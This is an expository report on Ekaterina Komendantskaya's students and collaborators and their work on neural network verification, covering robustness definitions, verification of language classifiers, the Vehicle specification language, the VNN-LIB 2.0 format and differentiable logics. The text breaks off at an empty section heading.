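# Ekaterina Komendantskaya's students and collaborators and their influence on neural network verification

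## The research group and the problem of saying what a network should do

Ekaterina Komendantskaya is a professor of computer science at Heriot-Watt University in Edinburgh and at the University of Southampton. One of her main fields is neural network verification, which means proving mathematically that a trained network satisfies a stated property for every input in a given region, including untested ones. In 2019 she set up the Lab for AI Verification at Heriot-Watt, at first as a local meeting point for roboticists, logicians and programming-language researchers. Its students, postdocs and partners now work on every stage from stating a requirement in words to proving that a network meets it. The first obstacle is writing a specification, a precise logical statement of what the network must do, because nobody knows how to write one for most networks.

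### What a verifier does

A network that sorts inputs into classes is a function f that takes a list of numbers, such as the pixels of an image, and returns a score for each class. The network picks the class with the highest score. Testing runs f on a finite number of inputs, while a verifier can cover infinitely many at once. The verifier takes the network, a condition P on the inputs and a condition Q on the outputs, and searches for an input x for which P(x) and Q(f(x)) both hold. The user normally chooses Q to describe the bad outcome. For example, P might cover every image within a small distance of one photograph of a stop sign, and Q might mean that some other sign gets the highest score. If no input meets both conditions, the network is provably safe in that region. If one does, the verifier returns it as a counterexample.

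Marabou, the most important verifier for this report, comes from Guy Katz's team at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem. It is complete, meaning that it always reaches a yes or a no given enough time. This is possible because the neurons in many networks compute max(x, 0), which is linear on either side of zero. Marabou splits the problem into cases, one for each combination of sides, and solves each with linear arithmetic. Thirty such neurons allow up to 2³⁰ cases, over a billion, and the general problem is NP-complete, so Marabou needs to discard most cases early to be practical. Incomplete verifiers such as ERAN instead compute outer bounds on the network's possible outputs. They are faster, but return "unknown" when the bounds are too loose. Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, count more than a dozen verifiers.

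Engineers usually verify a program as it stands, but in CONVENER, a project of 2020–21, Komendantskaya and David Aspinall of the University of Edinburgh allowed the network to change. They did so because many different networks classify the same data about equally well, and users seldom care which one they get. According to the project summary, which Imperial College London hosts, an engineer whose network fails verification may retrain it, shrink it or simplify its neurons, and then try again with the same specification. Komendantskaya and Aspinall call this loop continuous verification, and they expect it to run indefinitely where new data keep arriving.

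### Students, postdocs and partners

Two grants funded much of the group's recent work. EPSRC, the British research council for engineering, funded the first, AISEC (AI Secure and Explainable by Construction), which was worth £800,000 and ran from September 2020 to May 2025. Heriot-Watt University lists its holders as Komendantskaya, Aspinall, Robert Atkey of Strathclyde, Verena Rieser of Heriot-Watt and Burkhard Schafer of Edinburgh. The second came from Safeguarded AI, a programme of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). Atkey and Komendantskaya held it with Matteo Capucci and Radu Mardare from September 2024 to August 2026, for a project on quantitative logics for safe machine learning.

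Marco Casadio was Komendantskaya's master's student and then her doctoral student. Heriot-Watt University dates his PhD to 2025, with the thesis *Formal and Geometric Foundations for Deep Learning under Safety Constraints*. Daniel Kienitz finished in 2024 with a thesis on how the geometry of data affects networks. Natalia Ślusarz, once an undergraduate student of Komendantskaya's, wrote her doctoral thesis on a unifying framework for differentiable logics, which turn logical formulas into training objectives. She is now a research associate at the University of Manchester, where she works on formal methods for autonomous robots. Remi Desmartin won the prize for the best master's dissertation in 2021, then began a PhD project on theorem provers for network verification, funded by the company Imandra for 2022–2025. His page at the Edinburgh Centre for Robotics still lists him as a current student.

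Colin Kessler's doctoral topic is the safe design of airborne autonomous systems. Heriot-Watt University's *Research Papers* lists him as first author of a 2025 case study on controllers for gliding drones. Joshua Smart's prize-winning 2025 bachelor's dissertation at Southampton connected Vehicle, the group's specification language, to the theorem prover Rocq.

The postdocs already had doctorates from elsewhere, so they count as Komendantskaya's collaborators rather than her students. Matthew Daggitt took his PhD at Cambridge in 2019, joined Heriot-Watt as an AISEC research associate, and by 2025 was at the University of Western Australia. Luca Arnaboldi held an AISEC post at Edinburgh and has since moved to the University of Birmingham. Wen Kokke, a programming-languages researcher, divided her time between Edinburgh and Heriot-Watt during the project and gave Strathclyde as her affiliation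 in the 2022 case study discussed below. Katz and his colleagues Omri Isac, Guy Amir and Idan Refaeli are outside partners with their own research programme.

### Four meanings of robustness

Komendantskaya and Katz called their joint 2021–22 project "Neural Network Verification: in search of the missing spec". The official summary at Imperial College London describes the problem. People train networks for perception precisely because they cannot write down what makes an image a picture of a cat. The ideal distribution of data is unknown, so a network is only as good as the sample it is trained on, and without a specification it is unclear what would count as a bug. The project aimed to find and formalise more properties that a verifier could check.

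Robustness was the natural place to begin. Even very accurate networks can change their answer when someone alters an image by an amount the eye does not notice. The requirement that they should not do so is a real specification. It is also one that data alone cannot teach, as Cordeiro and colleagues point out, because it concerns all the inputs that are missing from the dataset. Yet researchers had been using the word for different things. Casadio, Komendantskaya and colleagues (2021), in *Neural Network Robustness as a Verification Property*, which appeared at the Computer-Aided Verification conference in 2022, separated four of them. Let x̂ be an image from the dataset, y its correct class, and ε the largest change to the input that should be harmless. The four definitions are:

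- Classification robustness: ∀x: |x − x̂| ≤ ε ⇒ arg max f(x) = y. The correct class keeps the highest score.
- Strong classification robustness: ∀x: |x − x̂| ≤ ε ⇒ f(x)ᵧ > η. The score of the correct class stays above a fixed bar η.
- Standard robustness: ∀x: |x − x̂| ≤ ε ⇒ ‖f(x) − f(x̂)‖ ≤ δ. The scores move by at most δ.
- Lipschitz robustness: ∀x: |x − x̂| ≤ ε ⇒ ‖f(x) − f(x̂)‖ ≤ L·|x − x̂|. The scores move by at most L times the change in the input.

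Common training methods aim at different items on this list, often implicitly. Data augmentation, which adds altered copies of the images to the training set, aims at classification robustness. Adversarial training searches for the most damaging alteration of each image and trains on that. Casadio and colleagues read it as aiming at standard robustness. The strong version of classification robustness uses a threshold on a single score instead of arg max because training needs a gradient, a direction in which to improve, and arg max does not provide one.

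Some of the definitions imply others. Lipschitz robustness with constant L implies standard robustness with δ = εL, since the input moves by at most ε. The converse fails because standard robustness allows the scores to jump by δ over an arbitrarily short distance. Strong classification robustness implies classification robustness if the scores are probabilities and η is above 0.5, because then no other class can reach the same score. The implication can fail for lower η. At η = 0.4, for example, a correct class with 42% meets the threshold even if another class has 45%.

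Neither standard robustness nor classification robustness implies the other. Casadio and colleagues show this with two imagined images of a handwritten 7. The network gives one an 85% chance of being a 7 and the other only 51%. The table adds a tolerance of ten percentage points for standard robustness.

| Score for "7", before and after a small change | Classification robustness | Standard robustness |
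|---|---|---|
| 85% → 83% | holds | holds |
| 85% → 45%, now read as a 9 | fails | fails |
| 51% → 91% | holds | fails |
| 51% → 49%, now read as a 9 | fails | holds |

Standard robustness and classification robustness agree on the clear image but give opposite results on the doubtful one. Casadio and colleagues favour standard robustness there, because a little noise should not make a network nearly certain, while a drop from 51% to 49% matters little. Classification robustness also implicitly assumes that no training image lies near a boundary between classes. If one does, the specification can contradict itself.

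In their 2022 experiments, the researchers tested whether training a network to satisfy one definition also made it satisfy another. They used two sets of small greyscale images, Fashion MNIST (clothing) and a reduced collection of German traffic signs, each with ten classes. For each set they trained a plain baseline network and three more, each with an extra penalty for breaking one of the definitions. They limited the hidden layer to 30 neurons to keep the networks small enough for Marabou to handle. Then they ran Marabou on 200 test images with ε = 0.1. Each cell shows the percentage of images for which Marabou proved the property, with clothing before the slash and traffic signs after it.

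| Property to prove | Baseline | Trained for strong classification | Trained for standard | Trained for Lipschitz |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classification | 1.5 / 0.5 | 2.0 / 1.0 | 2.0 / 3.0 | 34.0 / 4.5 |
| Standard | 0.5 / 0.0 | 1.0 / 0.0 | 65.8 / 24.0 | 100.0 / 97.0 |

Training for the stronger Lipschitz property worked better for proving standard robustness than training for standard robustness itself, so Casadio and colleagues recommend training for the stronger property and verifying the weaker one. But with L = 10 and ε = 0.1, the Lipschitz penalty penalized changes in the scores above 1, while the standard property allowed changes of up to 10. Part of the gain may therefore come from the target being ten times tighter, regardless of its form.

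The evidence for the classification pair is thin. Training for the strong version raised the proven share from 1.5% to 2.0% on clothing and from 0.5% to 1.0% on signs, which is one extra image out of 200 in each case. Lipschitz training achieved a much larger 34% on clothing, but that result does not follow from the logic, and the figure for traffic signs is only 4.5%. Although Lipschitz robustness was useful as a training target in 2022, no network satisfied it on a single image, so it has no row in the table.

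The same study gives a good reason to use a verifier. On networks with 100 hidden neurons, random sampling around the images found no violations of standard robustness and fewer than 2% for strong classification robustness, so a tester who relied on sampling would have passed them. Gradient-based attacks did find violations, and small networks trained with data augmentation did even worse against these attacks than the baseline. Augmentation did help in an 18-layer network, but less than any method that trained on the property directly.

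### Verifying a language classifier

This approach suits images, because every point near an image is also an image, but it does not suit sentences. A program can turn a sentence into a vector, called its embedding, but most points near that vector correspond to no sentence. The group uses the term "embedding gap" for the mismatch between regions of numbers and what they mean to people. *ANTONIO* (Casadio, Arnaboldi and colleagues, 2023) presented a Python library that prepares language datasets and models for ERAN and Marabou. In 2024 the group used the library to supply safeNLP, the first language benchmark in VNN-COMP, the annual competition between verifiers. The benchmark also appears in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) and *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026).

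Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues (2025), in *NLP verification*, developed the method in full. They chose two tasks in which a mistake could have legal or medical consequences. The R-U-A-Robot dataset has 6,800 sentences, half of which ask, clearly or possibly, whether the speaker is talking to a machine. The other dataset has 2,917 queries, including 1,417 medical ones that a chatbot might do better not to answer. In both tasks, the network only has to recognise the sensitive questions.

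The procedure starts from one sensitive sentence, for example "Can u tell me if you are a chatbot?". A program produces variants of it by swapping letters, dropping words or rephrasing the whole sentence. A small language model, Sentence-BERT, turns the sentence and its variants into vectors. The researchers rotate the data so that the directions of greatest spread line up with the axes, which allows a tighter box around the vectors. They then enclose the vectors in the smallest box that holds them all, running from the lowest value to the highest in each dimension. Six variants of the example give seven vectors and one box, and the 3,400 sensitive sentences of R-U-A-Robot give 3,400 boxes. The researchers then use adversarial training, searching for damaging inputs only within the boxes. Finally, a verifier checks whether the network gives every point in each box the correct label.

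The older alternative draws a cube of fixed size around each sentence. Casadio and colleagues compared the two methods by the share of regions a verifier could prove and the share of a large set of machine-generated variants that fell inside the regions. The figures, from the preprint *NLP Verification* (2024), are for the verifier ERAN and a network without robust training.

| Region | R-U-A-Robot: proven / variants inside | Medical: proven / variants inside |
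|---|---|---|
| Cube, ε = 0.005 | 88.67% / 1.95% | 97.86% / 0.09% |
| Cube, ε = 0.05 | 0.00% / 38.47% | 5.00% / 28.49% |
| Box around variants | 1.80% / 47.67% | 50.09% / 28.74% |
| One box for the whole class | 0.00% / 50.91% | 0.00% / 37.13% |

Verification rates can mislead when read alone. In the top row, nearly 98% of the tiny medical cubes passed, but together they contained only 10 of 11,209 variants. The boxes balance verification and coverage better, though on medical queries their advantage is almost entirely a higher verification rate, since they contain hardly more variants than the larger cubes. The variants are automatic alterations of sentences that the researchers had used to draw the regions, so the coverage figures do not estimate how many new questions from real users would fall inside.

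Training on the boxes raised the share proven with Marabou from 11.69% to 45.12% on R-U-A-Robot and from 61.57% to 82.24% on medical queries, and lowered accuracy by about one percentage point. The best results on any type of box were 45.87% and 83.48%. Adding the variants to the training data without an adversarial search lowered the share on the medical boxes to 38.22%.

Casadio and colleagues attribute the result to the semantic knowledge used to build the boxes. Their tables support this only in part. A network trained on plain cubes came close on the same R-U-A-Robot boxes, at 41.93%, but reached only 66.22% on the medical ones. The choice of verifier made as large a difference. On the same medical network, ERAN proved 57.36% of the boxes, Marabou 82.24% and αβ-CROWN, the winner of the 2024 competition, 88.41%.

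A proof that the network treats every point in a box alike does not guarantee that every sentence in the box means the same thing. To measure how often meanings differed, Casadio and colleagues also altered the harmless sentences and counted the boxes that contained at least one of them. This happened in five of twelve experiments, all on R-U-A-Robot, and never in more than 0.09% of the boxes, or about three in 3,400. One such sentence was "You a liar", a variant of "Are you a liar", which is very close to "Are you a robot".

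That figure is reassuring, but it omits another source of error. If altering a sensitive sentence changes its meaning, the box still expands to include the altered sentence, and this error is not counted. Two annotators reviewed 290 pairs of originals and variants. One judged that roughly 88% of the variants had kept their label, and the other judged that roughly 85% had, but they often disagreed about which ones. So perhaps one variant in eight did not belong in its box.

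This work does not verify a large language model. The network in the main experiments had two layers and took 30 numbers as input, and the proof did not cover Sentence-BERT, which has 22 million parameters. Casadio and colleagues say the best verifiers can handle at most tens of millions of parameters. The base version of BERT, a language model from 2018, has 110 million, and modern systems have billions. The researchers doubt that verifiers will ever catch up. They suggest putting a small verified classifier in front of the chatbot to send sensitive questions to a tightly controlled, rule-based system. In their best configuration, the verified boxes contained 70.6% of the medical variants and 21.65% of the R-U-A-Robot ones. The filter may still work for a question outside the boxes, but without a proof.

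## The Vehicle specification language and the VNN-LIB standard

Casadio's boxes around sentences were one way to deal with the embedding gap between a network's numbers and their meaning. The problem is more manageable for machines that measure the physical world, because engineers know the formula that turns a measurement into an input. For example, a controller may rescale a distance in metres to a number between 0 and 1. To train the network, verify it and then reason about the whole machine, an engineer normally has to write one requirement in three formats and trust that they agree, but Vehicle lets the engineer write it once.

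### One specification, three translations

In *Vehicle*, Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues (2025) split a safety proof into three statements. Let f be the network, e the function that encodes real-world quantities as the network's inputs, and u the function that decodes its outputs.

- The network f meets a property Ξ over its raw inputs and outputs. A verifier such as Marabou can prove this.
- Any network that meets Ξ also meets a property Φ in real-world units once e and u surround it. Verifiers cannot reason about arbitrary encodings, and a person working by hand might face a formula over tens of thousands of inputs.
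- Any component that meets Φ keeps the whole system safe. This suits an interactive theorem prover, software in which a person builds a proof and the machine checks each step.

Vehicle bridges the gap by computing Ξ automatically from Φ, e and u. Its main contributors, Daggitt, Kokke and Atkey, designed it with Komendantskaya and some help from Arnaboldi. Daggitt and Kokke wrote the software with help from Atkey and Ślusarz. The language is functional and typed. Its types record the dimensions of every array, so the compiler catches a wrong index before verification starts.

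For training, Vehicle turns the specification into a loss function, a score for how badly a network breaks the property. The user can choose among five differentiable logics, which the next section describes. A network with a low score may break the property on some inputs, so it still needs verification.

To verify a property, Vehicle produces queries for Marabou, rewriting every real-world variable in terms of the network's inputs and outputs. It translates any counterexample back into real-world units. The queries preserve the property exactly, but only for networks that compute with real numbers. Actual networks use rounded numbers of 4 to 32 bits, and the rounding can invalidate a proof. Vehicle also cannot verify anything that Marabou cannot. It rejects specifications with non-linear constraints or with alternating "for all" and "there exists", and reports which part caused the problem.

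Vehicle exports the property to theorem provers as a statement without a proof, and represents the network as a function with unknown contents. It stores the verification result with a hash, a short fingerprint of the network file. When the prover Agda checks the exported code, which can happen several times a minute, Vehicle compares hashes instead of running Marabou again. If someone has retrained the network since verification, the hashes differ and the Agda proof fails.

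Atkey, Daggitt and Kokke proved in Agda that the translations into loss functions and queries are sound and correspond to each other. Those proofs do not cover the export to theorem provers.

### Keeping a car on the road

The main example adapts a problem from 1990, for which Robert Boyer, Milton Green and J Moore verified a hand-written controller. A car drives along a straight road that extends 3 metres to either side of the centre line. At each time step the crosswind changes by at most 1, and the sensor misjudges the car's position by at most 0.25. The network receives the current sensor reading x₀ and the previous one x₁, and returns a change in sideways velocity. Its specification is:

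|x₀| ≤ 3.25 and |x₁| ≤ 3.25 ⇒ |f(x₀, x₁) + 2x₀ − x₁| < 1.25

The network's output must therefore stay within 1.25 of the linear rule x₁ − 2x₀. This rule equals −x₀ − (x₀ − x₁), so it corrects both the car's current offset and its drift since the last reading.

The network's inputs are rescaled readings z = (x + 4)/8, so the range from −3.25 to 3.25 becomes 0.09375 to 0.90625. Substituting x = 8z − 4 into the specification gives two queries, one for each way of breaking the bound. With y as the network's output, Marabou searches for inputs with y + 16z₀ − 8z₁ ≥ 5.25, and then for inputs with y + 16z₀ − 8z₁ ≤ 2.75. If neither query has a solution, the network meets the specification. The specification stays in metres because an engineer would struggle to relate these formulas to the road.

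The rest of the proof concerns the car. In the model, each new position is the old position plus the velocity and the wind. Suppose the car's last two positions were on the road. Both sensor readings were then within 3.25 of zero, so the verified bound applies. Write ε₁ and ε₀ for the sensor's errors at the earlier and later of these positions, δ for the next change in the wind, and r for the network's deviation from the linear rule. Most terms cancel, leaving:

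next position = ε₁ − 2ε₀ + r + δ

The size of the right-hand side is less than 0.25 + 0.5 + 1.25 + 1 = 3, so the next position is also on the road. The same argument applies to every later step. The wind can grow without limit, because only its changes appear in the formula. Daggitt and colleagues carried out this induction in Agda.

Automated tools that analyse a network and its surroundings together can seldom handle more than a few hundred time steps. Samuel Teuber of the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology and his colleagues had already obtained guarantees that hold for all time by splitting the problem in two, but they connected the two parts with pen and paper. Vehicle makes that connection in software. The car is still a toy example, as its creators say, because a real controller would also have to reach destinations and avoid obstacles.

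### Four theorem provers and a medical device

In *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice* (2026), Daggitt, Komendantskaya and colleagues extended Vehicle's export beyond Agda to Rocq, Isabelle/HOL and Imandra, and proved the car safe in all four provers. Teuber built the Isabelle/HOL version, and Grant Passmore of the company Imandra built the Imandra version. Alessandro Bruni of the IT University of Copenhagen worked on Rocq with Smart and Alistair Sirman, a doctoral student at Southampton. Each export took under 1,000 lines of code inside Vehicle, compared with about 60,000 lines of Haskell for training and verification.

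The team used Rocq's extensive calculus libraries for a harder example, a device that doses the antibiotic vancomycin. The network takes the patient's drug concentration, temperature, white blood cell count, age and weight, and returns a dose. The concentration from each dose rises to a peak and then decays. The specification requires that the current concentration plus the peak from the new dose not exceed a safe limit. With the constants in the exported file, a dose D adds at most about 0.0415·D, and the limit is 30. A patient whose concentration is already 20 could therefore receive at most about 240 units.

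The Rocq proof again uses induction, here over the number of doses. It requires the gap between doses to be at least as long as a dose takes to peak. All earlier doses are then past their peaks when the next one arrives, so their combined concentration can only fall. The safety condition at the moment of dosing therefore covers every later moment until the following dose. The peak involves irrational numbers, which Vehicle replaces with fractions slightly above or below them, and Rocq proves that these bounds are correct. The whole proof is about 1,200 lines long, and the team believes it is the first of its kind for a continuous system in a general-purpose theorem prover.

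The result covers overdose but not effective treatment, since a network that gave almost no drug would also pass. The team built the network using simulated data to show that the specification could be satisfied. Because Marabou has trouble with strict inequalities, the researchers exported an adapted specification that applies the main rule only up to 99% of the limit and, above that, only keeps the dose below 0.001 units. This allows a tiny overshoot at the limit, so the exported properties do not quite establish what the Rocq theorem requires.

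All four provers accept the network's property without proving it. In Rocq and Imandra it is an axiom, and in Agda it is a stored result confirmed by Vehicle. In Isabelle/HOL it is an explicit assumption within a self-contained module, so a user could later replace it with a proof. An error in Marabou or Vehicle's compiler could therefore make the final theorem wrong without the prover detecting it. Only the Agda and Rocq versions connect to the stored fingerprints. Daggitt and colleagues give a written argument that the export is sound, assuming that Vehicle's type-checker and related components work correctly.

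Putting everything inside one prover would avoid much of this trust, but the team considers that infeasible. Trained networks can have millions of parameters, and earlier attempts to represent them in Rocq, Isabelle/HOL and Imandra supported only three kinds of operation, compared with about 3,500 in the machine-learning library PyTorch. The team thinks Vehicle is unlikely to misstate a property because its language is small. The language is much simpler than a prover's logic, but users must trust its compiler, which is a large program.

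### Verification as a programming language problem

In 2025, Komendantskaya, Daggitt and nine other researchers from Britain, France, Israel and the United States made a broader case for this kind of work in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*. They argue that the field has concentrated on faster algorithms and neglected the languages around them. Researchers who train networks and researchers who verify them each write their own version of a property, and the versions sometimes differ even for robustness. Verifiers also analyse an idealised copy of the network, which can behave differently from the network that runs. The paper calls this mismatch the implementation gap. Kai Jia and Martin Rinard, for example, showed how to find inputs that break a "proven" property once the network runs with ordinary rounded arithmetic.

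The 11 authors list five things a complete system would need: a precise semantics, a way to close the embedding gap, a way to close the implementation gap, checkable proofs, and support for training. No existing tool has all five. They credit Vehicle with at least partly addressing semantics, the embedding gap and training, and Marabou with addressing the implementation gap and checkable proofs. They credit α,β-CROWN, one of the fastest verifiers, with none of the five. Their ideal is a single language that can describe the training, the network and its required properties together.

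Vehicle's closest rival is CAISAR, a platform from the French research agency CEA. CAISAR compiles one specification for many verifiers and can combine several of them, whereas Vehicle connects to far fewer tools. A comparison co-written by developers of both languages also credits CAISAR with addressing the implementation gap, but notes that its types do not track array dimensions and that it offers neither training nor export to theorem provers. The comparison is informed but not independent. Vehicle's developers add that Vehicle does not solve the problem of the missing specification for images and text.

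### A stricter common format

Most verifiers read queries in VNN-LIB, a shared file format that VNN-COMP uses. The 2025 paper criticised the first version at length. Daggitt then led a redesign at the University of Western Australia with Ann Roy and Allen Antony, and with Andrea Gimelli of the University of Genoa. *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) identifies four defects in version 1.0 and describes solutions to them.

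| | Version 1.0 | Version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Syntax | No formal grammar, so verifiers accept incompatible variants | A formal grammar |
| Expressive power | One network with one input array and one output array | Several networks, inputs and outputs, and access to hidden layers |
| Types | No way to state which kind of numbers a query concerns | A declared type for every input and output |
| Semantics | No formal definition of what a query means | A mathematical definition of when a query has a solution |

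Support for several networks matters for properties that compare two runs of a network. For example, to check that a larger input never produces a smaller output, a verifier must analyse the same network on two inputs at once. Users of version 1.0 had to merge two copies into one artificial network. In version 2.0 they declare two networks and mark them as equal, which also lets the verifier reuse results from one copy for the other.

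Defining the semantics was harder, because a VNN-LIB query refers to a network in a separate file. That file normally uses ONNX, a common format that keeps changing and has no formal semantics. Roy and colleagues therefore define VNN-LIB in terms of an abstract "network theory", a list of everything a network format must define, such as its number types and the function that each network computes. A new ONNX release then requires a new set of definitions but no new version of VNN-LIB. However, the meaning of a query remains incomplete until somebody defines ONNX precisely. A working group began part of that task in 2024 but had not announced a release date by 2026.

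Many verifiers treat networks as if they computed with exact real numbers, although networks actually run with rounded ones. Version 2.0 doesn't solve this problem but makes it explicit. Users can now declare the type "real" in a query, which allows the verifier to assume exact arithmetic and acknowledges that the answer may be wrong for the network as it actually runs. The team also formalised the standard in Agda to rule out internal contradictions, and others can use that version to prove their own tools correct.

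Version 1.0 of VNN-LIB needed a couple of thousand lines to state a robustness property that takes one line of mathematics, and it could not refer to a dataset. Version 2.0 leaves some of the complaints in the 2025 paper unresolved. It still has no quantifiers, reusable definitions or links to datasets, so languages such as Vehicle and CAISAR have to provide them.

The standard is linked to Vehicle mainly through Daggitt, who brought the same emphasis on types, semantics and Agda. Its notation comes instead from SMT-LIB, an older format for logic solvers, and Stefano Demarchi, Dario Guidotti, Luca Pulina and Armando Tacchella described version 1.0 in 2023. Roy and colleagues thank 16 people, including Kokke, Katz and several CAISAR developers. Komendantskaya is neither an author nor among them, so her influence here comes through the 2025 critique and her former postdoc.

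### Who uses them

Daggitt (2025) announced the new format in *Release of Version 2.0 of VNN-LIB standard* on 14 December 2025, along with libraries for reading it in C++, Python and Julia. He also planned to have students offer to upgrade other teams' verifiers. The VNN-LIB project now keeps a database of what conforming verifiers can do, which it fills by installing each verifier and querying it with a standard command.

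VNN-COMP adopted the format in 2026. According to *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, all 24 benchmarks in the regular track came in both version 1.0 and version 2.0. In the extended track, four of the six came only in version 2.0, including one that tests whether larger inputs give larger outputs. The organisers describe the format as widely adopted and hope to drop version 1.0 in 2027. Because four of the organisers co-wrote the 2025 paper, their enthusiasm is less useful as evidence than the scores.

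Each benchmark in the extended track was worth at most 100 points, so any verifier with more than 200 must have solved problems available only in the new format. α,β-CROWN (600 points), Vibecheck (574), PyRAT (478) and NNV (271.3) all passed that mark. CORA, from the Technical University of Munich, scored 158, and its entries include two of the four new benchmarks. Developers of PyRAT and NNV co-wrote the 2025 paper, but the teams behind α,β-CROWN, Vibecheck and CORA had no part in it or in Vehicle. Teams outside Komendantskaya's circle have therefore adopted the format, although a competition gives them a strong reason to support it. Support was also uneven. Some tools fell back on version 1.0 when they encountered unfamiliar constructs, and SobolBox still read only the old format.

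There is less evidence of influence for Vehicle itself. Its developers and co-authors produced both the car and the medical-device proofs. Teuber, Bruni and Passmore brought it to new institutions, but as collaborators. Some of the by-products may be used more widely. Mathematical Components, a major Rocq library, has accepted the team's code for multi-dimensional arrays, and its companion library for calculus, which Bruni co-authored, has accepted lemmas from the medical-device proof.

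VNN-LIB 2.0 could make Vehicle less dependent on a few verifiers, since Daggitt and colleagues require new verifiers to support the standard before connecting them. Vehicle's language can already express the non-linear specifications that many standard control problems need. The verifiers that could check these specifications do not yet support VNN-LIB 2.0, so the team has left those problems for later.

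## Turning logical requirements into training objectives

Networks that learn only from data usually fail verification, so continuous verification must also train them on the specification. One way to do this is with differentiable logics, which translate formulas into loss functions. The idea came from outside Komendantskaya's group. Marc Fischer and colleagues introduced DL2 (Deep Learning with Differentiable Logics) in 2019, and Peter Varnai and Dimos Dimarogonas designed a logic for control problems in 2020. Emile van Krieken, Erman Acar and Frank van Harmelen studied how fuzzy logics, an older family in which statements can be partly true, behave as loss functions. Komendantskaya's group has mainly contributed theory, including common definitions, machine-checked proofs and, in 2026, a new logic.

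### From a formula to a loss

For each training example x̂, the network tries to minimise

prediction loss + λ · (worst violation score among inputs near x̂)

where λ balances the two goals. Finding the true worst case would be as hard as verification, so training relies on a search called projected gradient descent. The search repeatedly moves the input in the direction that raises the violation score fastest, and pulls it back whenever it leaves the permitted region. Training then adjusts the network to lower the score at the input it found. Both steps need a gradient.

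Most specifications have several parts, so the logic needs a rule for "and". Suppose a network has two requirements with violation scores of 1 and 0, where 0 means exactly met. The natural rule is to take the maximum, since both requirements hold only if the worse one does. But the maximum gives no gradient for the second requirement, so training could make that requirement worse without penalty until it became the larger violation.

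Quantitative Linear Logic (QLL), which Flinkow, Capucci and colleagues (2026) tested in *Quantitative Linear Logic for Neuro-Symbolic Learning and Verification*, uses a smooth approximation to the maximum:

a and b = (1/p) · log(e^(pa) + e^(pb))

The number p controls how closely the formula approximates the maximum. With p = 1, scores of 1 and 0 give log(e + 1) ≈ 1.31, compared with a maximum of 1.

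| Rule for "and" | Scores 1 and 0 | Gradients | Scores 0 and 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 1 | 1 and 0 | 0 |
| QLL, p = 1 | 1.31 | 0.73 and 0.27 | 0.69 |
| QLL, p = 5 | 1.001 | 0.993 and 0.007 | 0.14 |

At p = 1, training mainly corrects the broken requirement but still helps keep the other one satisfied. The last column shows the error that smoothing introduces, since two requirements that are exactly met still score log 2 ≈ 0.69. Raising p reduces this error but also removes most of the second requirement's gradient.

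### Three properties that cannot coexist

Varnai and Dimarogonas proved that some such price is unavoidable. No rule for "and" on the real numbers can have all three of these properties:

- Idempotence: "a and a" has the same score as a, so repeating a requirement changes nothing.
- Associativity: "(a and b) and c" has the same score as "a and (b and c)", so grouping does not matter.
- Shadow-lifting: improving either part always improves the whole, so neither part is hidden in the other's shadow.

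To see why, suppose all three properties hold, and write a∘b for the combined score of a and b. Then a∘(a∘b) = (a∘a)∘b = a∘b. Under shadow-lifting, combining a with two different scores always gives different results, so a∘b must equal b. The mirror-image argument shows that a∘b must also equal a. Any two scores would then be equal, which is impossible.

Every differentiable logic therefore gives something up.

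| Logic | Possible scores | Rule for "and" | Property it lacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gödel (fuzzy) | 0 to 1, where 1 is true | min(a, b) | Shadow-lifting |
| Product (fuzzy) | 0 to 1, where 1 is true | a · b | Idempotence |
| DL2 | 0 upwards, where 0 is true | a + b | Idempotence |
| STL (Varnai and Dimarogonas) | Any real number | An average weighted towards the worst part | Associativity |
| QLL | Any real number, where 0 or less is true | The smooth maximum above | Idempotence, by (log 2)/p |

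STL is named after Signal Temporal Logic, a language for requirements about behavior over time, but only its way of combining scores is relevant here.

### Common definitions and machine-checked proofs

In 2023 these logics were still hard to compare, because their inventors had written them in different languages. DL2 had no general negation. STL's "and" had to take the whole list of requirements at once, because grouping them differently would change the score. None of the logics could formally express robustness, which needs a "for all" over infinitely many inputs. DL2 handled the "for all" outside the logic, by searching for bad inputs.

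*Logic of Differentiable Logics* (Ślusarz, Komendantskaya and colleagues, 2023) proposed one typed language that covers vectors, networks and quantifiers ("for all" and "there exists"). Users write a specification once and then choose a logic to interpret "and", "or", "not" and the comparisons. Everything else keeps the same meaning whichever logic they choose.

Ślusarz and Komendantskaya then rebuilt the framework in the theorem prover Coq, now called Rocq, with Reynald Affeldt of Japan's AIST, Alessandro Bruni, and Kathrin Stark of Heriot-Watt. They presented the result at a conference in 2024. *A Foundation for Differentiable Logics using Dependent Type Theory* (Affeldt, Bruni and colleagues, 2026) extended it.

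The prover exposed an error in the team's earlier work. Ślusarz and colleagues had added comparisons such as a ≤ b to the fuzzy logics, which require every score to lie between 0 and 1. Part of the scaling they used to meet this requirement was wrong. They had not written out a proof because the scaling had seemed obviously right.

Varnai and Dimarogonas had sketched a proof that STL is shadow-lifting, but only for requirements that already hold. In their formalisation, Affeldt and colleagues also proved the case in which requirements fail, which matters most at the start of training. If n requirements fail equally badly, each receives 1/n of the gradient. The proof needed L'Hôpital's rule, a standard result about limits that was missing from Rocq's main analysis library, so the team proved the rule and contributed it to the library.

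The 2026 paper uses dependent types to record which connectives each logic supports. Rocq then rejects a formula that a logic cannot interpret, such as the negation of a compound formula in DL2. The paper also relates the logics to residuated lattices, the algebra behind many non-classical logics. In a residuated lattice, "x and y" entails z exactly when y entails "x implies z". Gödel, Łukasiewicz, Yager and product logic all have this structure, and so does DL2 once the team adds its missing connectives, but STL does not. Affeldt and colleagues also wrote proof rules for DL2, which had none, and proved them sound.

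Only product logic and DL2 combined the right algebraic properties, shadow-lifting and sound proof rules, but both have practical drawbacks. In product logic, the gradient of "a and b" with respect to a is b, so training makes little progress when both parts are nearly false. DL2 has no general negation, and its gradient becomes zero once a requirement holds. Another approach came from STL, which has a parameter that works like QLL's p. As the parameter grows, STL's "and" approaches the minimum, which has the right algebraic properties but is no longer shadow-lifting.

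### The comparison at Maynooth

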